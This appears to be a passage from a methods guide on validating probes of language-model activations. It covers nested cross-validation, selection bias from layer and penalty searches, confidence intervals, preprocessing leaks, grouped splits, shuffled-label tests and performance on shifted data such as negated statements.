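3. Refit the winner on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for each outer fold and average the five outer scores.
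5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the final probe, and report the outer average as its estimated performance.

Suppose a dataset has 300 sentences and no signal, and each search uses 240 of the sentences. If the 160 candidates were independent, the winner's inner score would average about 59%, while the outer score would average 50%.

The five searches may select different layers. The outer score is still valid because it measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. But an analyst who wants to claim that a property is most readable at layer 16 should report which layer each search selected.

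Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of fits as

outer folds × (inner folds × candidates + 1)

With five folds in each loop and 160 candidates, nested cross-validation requires 4,005 fits, and the final search adds another 801. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out formula reduces the inner loop to one fit per candidate.

When n is small, losing training data is a bigger problem than computing time. With 100 sentences and five folds in each loop, an inner fit uses only 64 sentences. The search then chooses among candidates using noisy scores from models with many more parameters per sample than the final model. The analyst can reduce both problems by using leave-one-out in the inner loop, which trains on 79 sentences, and by fixing the layer in advance.

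Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of nesting on the 13 datasets. They tuned two settings of their nonlinear ridge classifier either once on all the data or afresh in each fold of a 10-fold cross-validation. Tuning once made the error look lower on every dataset, by 0.28 percentage points on average and by 1.19 at most. This bias is far smaller than the 13 points in the example of 160 probes, because they tuned only two settings and most of the datasets had several hundred samples. Even so, it was often as large as the differences between competing methods.

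Scores from studies with different protocols are therefore hard to compare. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when they retuned each one for every split. They then gave one classifier the median of the settings chosen on the first five splits, a common shortcut, and it appeared significantly better than the other two.

With enough data, a single untouched test set can replace the outer loop. *Before the Choice*, which studied whether a language model represents the path it doesn't pick through a small graph, compared 136 combinations of layer, rank and penalty with three random seeds each, or 408 fits. It fixed the winning probe and the success criterion before evaluating once on a separate test set. The best combination scored 0.030 in validation and 0.020 on the test set, both close to the 0.028 expected from random guessing. An analyst who changes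 the probe after seeing its test score and then tests again is using the test set for selection, and she needs new data for an unbiased score.

### Intervals for the final score

The simplest confidence interval for a cross-validated score treats the n held-out errors as independent and takes the standard error to be their standard deviation divided by √n. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that this interval can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 samples with 1,000 features, four of them relevant, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. Selection bias did not contribute to these misses, because the penalty was fixed.

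The errors aren't independent, because each sample is tested once and also helps train the models that predict the others. In this simulation, the true variance of the estimate was 2.65 times what the simple formula gives, so the intervals had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

Bates and colleagues propose a correction that they also call nested cross-validation, although it estimates uncertainty and doesn't choose a model:

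1. Hold out one fold and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest.
2. Square the difference between that estimate and the average error on the held-out fold.
3. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from the held-out fold being small, which is the variance of its errors divided by its size.
4. Average the result over all folds and many random splits to get the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate.

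The corrected intervals missed the true error 13% of the time in the same simulation. With 10 folds and the paper's 200 random splits, the method takes 20,000 fits. If every fit included a search over 160 probes, the total would be in the millions. An analyst who can't run that many can widen the simple interval by a factor of about 1.6, but this factor comes from one simulation and is only a rough guide.

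A separate test set makes the interval easier to calculate but usually wider. In the earlier worked choice, which had 60 test sentences, the 95% interval extended about 9 points either way. Nested cross-validation on all 300 sentences gives a simple interval of about 4 points either way, or 6.5 after widening. When the test set contains related samples, the analyst can compute the interval by repeatedly drawing whole clusters with replacement, as *Before the Choice* did with families of graphs. She doesn't refit the probe for each draw, so this avoids the bootstrap failures described in the section on cross-validation.

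Bates and colleagues also prove that, for least squares with Gaussian noise, the cross-validation estimate tracks the average error over possible training sets rather than the error of the model the analyst fitted. The estimate depends only on the residuals, while the fitted model's error depends on how far its coefficients are from the true ones. For given inputs, the two are independent, so an unusually good cross-validation score is no evidence that this fit is better than average.

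The earlier results on leave-one-out and GCV still hold, because in large samples the error of almost any fit is close to the average. Bates and colleagues found that the estimate followed the error of the individual fit only weakly when a penalty was used.

### Steps taken before the split

Nested cross-validation works only if the test fold has no influence on the probe, so features can't be chosen using all the data. Suppose an analyst has 300 sentences with 4,096 independent activations and random labels. She picks the ten activations that differ most between the classes, then cross-validates a class-means probe on those ten. The probe will score about 70%, although its accuracy on new sentences is 50%. The ten activations differ between the classes by chance, and the differences extend to the held-out sentences because those sentences were used to pick the activations. *Overfitting to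 Predictors and External Validation* points out that resampling can't measure the effect of a selection step done outside it. If the analyst chooses the ten activations again in each fold, using only the training sentences, the score falls to about 50%.

Many analysts think that preprocessing steps that ignore the labels, such as standardising or PCA, are safe to run before splitting the data. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, quote a leading textbook that says so and show that it isn't always true. In one of their examples, each sample belongs to one of C equally common categories, and the model predicts each category's average outcome. Before splitting the data, the analyst merges all categories that appear only once into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts zero.

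With 20 categories, 20 training samples, one held-out sample and no noise, the leave-one-out error averages 0.36, while the true error is 0.72. The leave-one-out error is lower because the held-out sample is included in the counts that decide which categories are merged. If its category appears once in the training data, the held-out sample raises the count to two, so the model keeps the category and predicts the sample perfectly. A new sample isn't included in the counts, so its category is more likely to have been merged.

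Cross-validation can also overestimate error, as it did when Moscovich and Rosset selected the highest-variance features using all the data before fitting a regression. They cite a study of gene measurements by Hornung and others (2015) in which PCA on all the data made the estimates too optimistic. Of 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validation.

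Including the test fold when standardising a few hundred activation vectors probably adds little bias, because one fold hardly changes the means and standard deviations. The analyst can easily avoid this bias by computing components and feature choices, like means and scales, on only the training part of each fold. Principal components computed from unlabelled text are also safe, as long as that text doesn't include the test sentences.

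### Keeping related samples together

Near-duplicates, sentences from one template and turns from one conversation can cause leaks too if they end up on both sides of a split. *Before the Choice* generated 300 families of graphs with 16 variants each, such as the same graph with renamed states or reordered rules. It assigned 74 families to validation and the other 226 to training, and drew its 2,625 training samples from those 226. If it had split the samples at random, almost every validation graph would have had variants in the training set.

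Four other probes in the study, which identified different states in the graphs, scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the training families but only 0.24 to 0.31 on new families. A random split would probably have produced scores between these ranges, which would have hidden part of the failure.

To make a grouped split, the analyst labels every sample with its group, such as its family or conversation, and assigns whole groups to folds. She has to do this in both loops of nested cross-validation. If only the outer loop keeps groups together, the inner loop can select weak penalties that help a probe memorise families, and the final probe then does badly on new families.

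The right way to group samples depends on what will be new when someone uses the probe. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 samples if the aim is to predict for new people. An analyst who wants a probe to work for new users should keep all of a user's conversations in one fold. Repeating a split at the wrong level many times makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

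### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

The shuffled-label test in the section on labelled examples repeats the choice of penalty and layer for every shuffle. This makes the test fair after a search through many candidates, because it compares the winner with the winners of the same search run on shuffled labels. For each shuffle, the analyst also has to repeat any feature selection and record the score she would have reported if those labels had been real.

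Comparing the winner with a single probe instead would be misleading. For 100 balanced test sentences and 160 independent probes without signal, the chances are:

| Accuracy | One probe scores at least this high | The best of 160 does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8% | 99% |
| 64% | 0.3% | 41% |
| 68% | 0.02% | 3% |

An accuracy of 64% would be strong evidence if the probe had been chosen in advance, but it is close to what a search of this size produces by chance. The values in the last column would be lower if the probes were correlated. The permutation test accounts for this because the candidates are correlated in the shuffled searches too.

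The test can also expose leaks. With balanced classes, the outer score on shuffled labels should average about 50%. If the analyst selected features using all the data and repeats that step for each shuffle, the shuffled searches will also score about 70%. Near-duplicates on both sides of a split also raise the shuffled scores if they share a label.

With 99 shuffles and 4,005 fits each, the test takes about 400,000 fits. For ridge regression with squared error, most of the computation depends only on the activations, so the analyst can do it once and reuse it for every shuffle. A significant result means the search found something related to the labels. The test doesn't correct the winning candidate's score, so she still needs the outer loop to estimate performance.

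### When new data differ from the old

Intervals and permutation tests deal with sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of samples from one source. They don't measure how well a probe will work on a different kind of data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect true statements failed on negated ones. One explanation, from Marks and Tegmark, is that such probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

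For example, the true statements in a dataset might resemble "Paris is in France" and the false ones "Paris is in Japan". A probe could separate them by detecting whether the two places are usually mentioned together. It would then classify "Paris is not in Japan" as false and "Paris is not in France" as true. If the dataset has no negations, every fold lacks them too, so cross-validation can't reveal the problem. Collecting 100,000 more affirmative statements would narrow the interval around the probe's score, but the probe wouldn't get any better at classifying negations.

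The analyst therefore needs test data that differ from the training data in the ways she expects to matter. Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of their original data but based their conclusions on other datasets. For example, they trained a probe to detect high-stakes situations, using single prompts written by a language model, and tested it on 2,984 real multi-turn conversations. If a dataset combines several sources, she can also hold out one source at a time, though this covers only differences already in the data.

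Scores on changed data have sampling error too. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has 54 examples from 27 scenarios. With 27 independent examples in each class, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.06. If the analyst uses these datasets to choose a layer or penalty, the winner's score on them has the same selection bias.

### What to report

The example describes a hypothetical probe for true statements.

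| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, n | 300 original sentences, with four versions of each (1,200 rows) |
| Parameters, p | 4,097 weights, so p/n is about 14 |
| Penalty | Ridge, with λ chosen from five values by log loss |
| Candidates tried | 160 (32 layers and 5 penalties), plus 160 in an abandoned search with a different prompt |
| Split unit | Original sentence, in both loops, with standardisation inside each fold |
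| Outer-loop score | 81%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 88% (simple interval widened by 1.6); layers chosen: 15, 16, 16, 16 and 18 |
| Controls | None of 99 searches on shuffled labels reached 81% (p = 0.01); a classifier using only the text scored 66%, and a probe on an untrained network 62% |
| Changed data | 58% on 200 negated statements, with a 95% interval from 51% to 65% |
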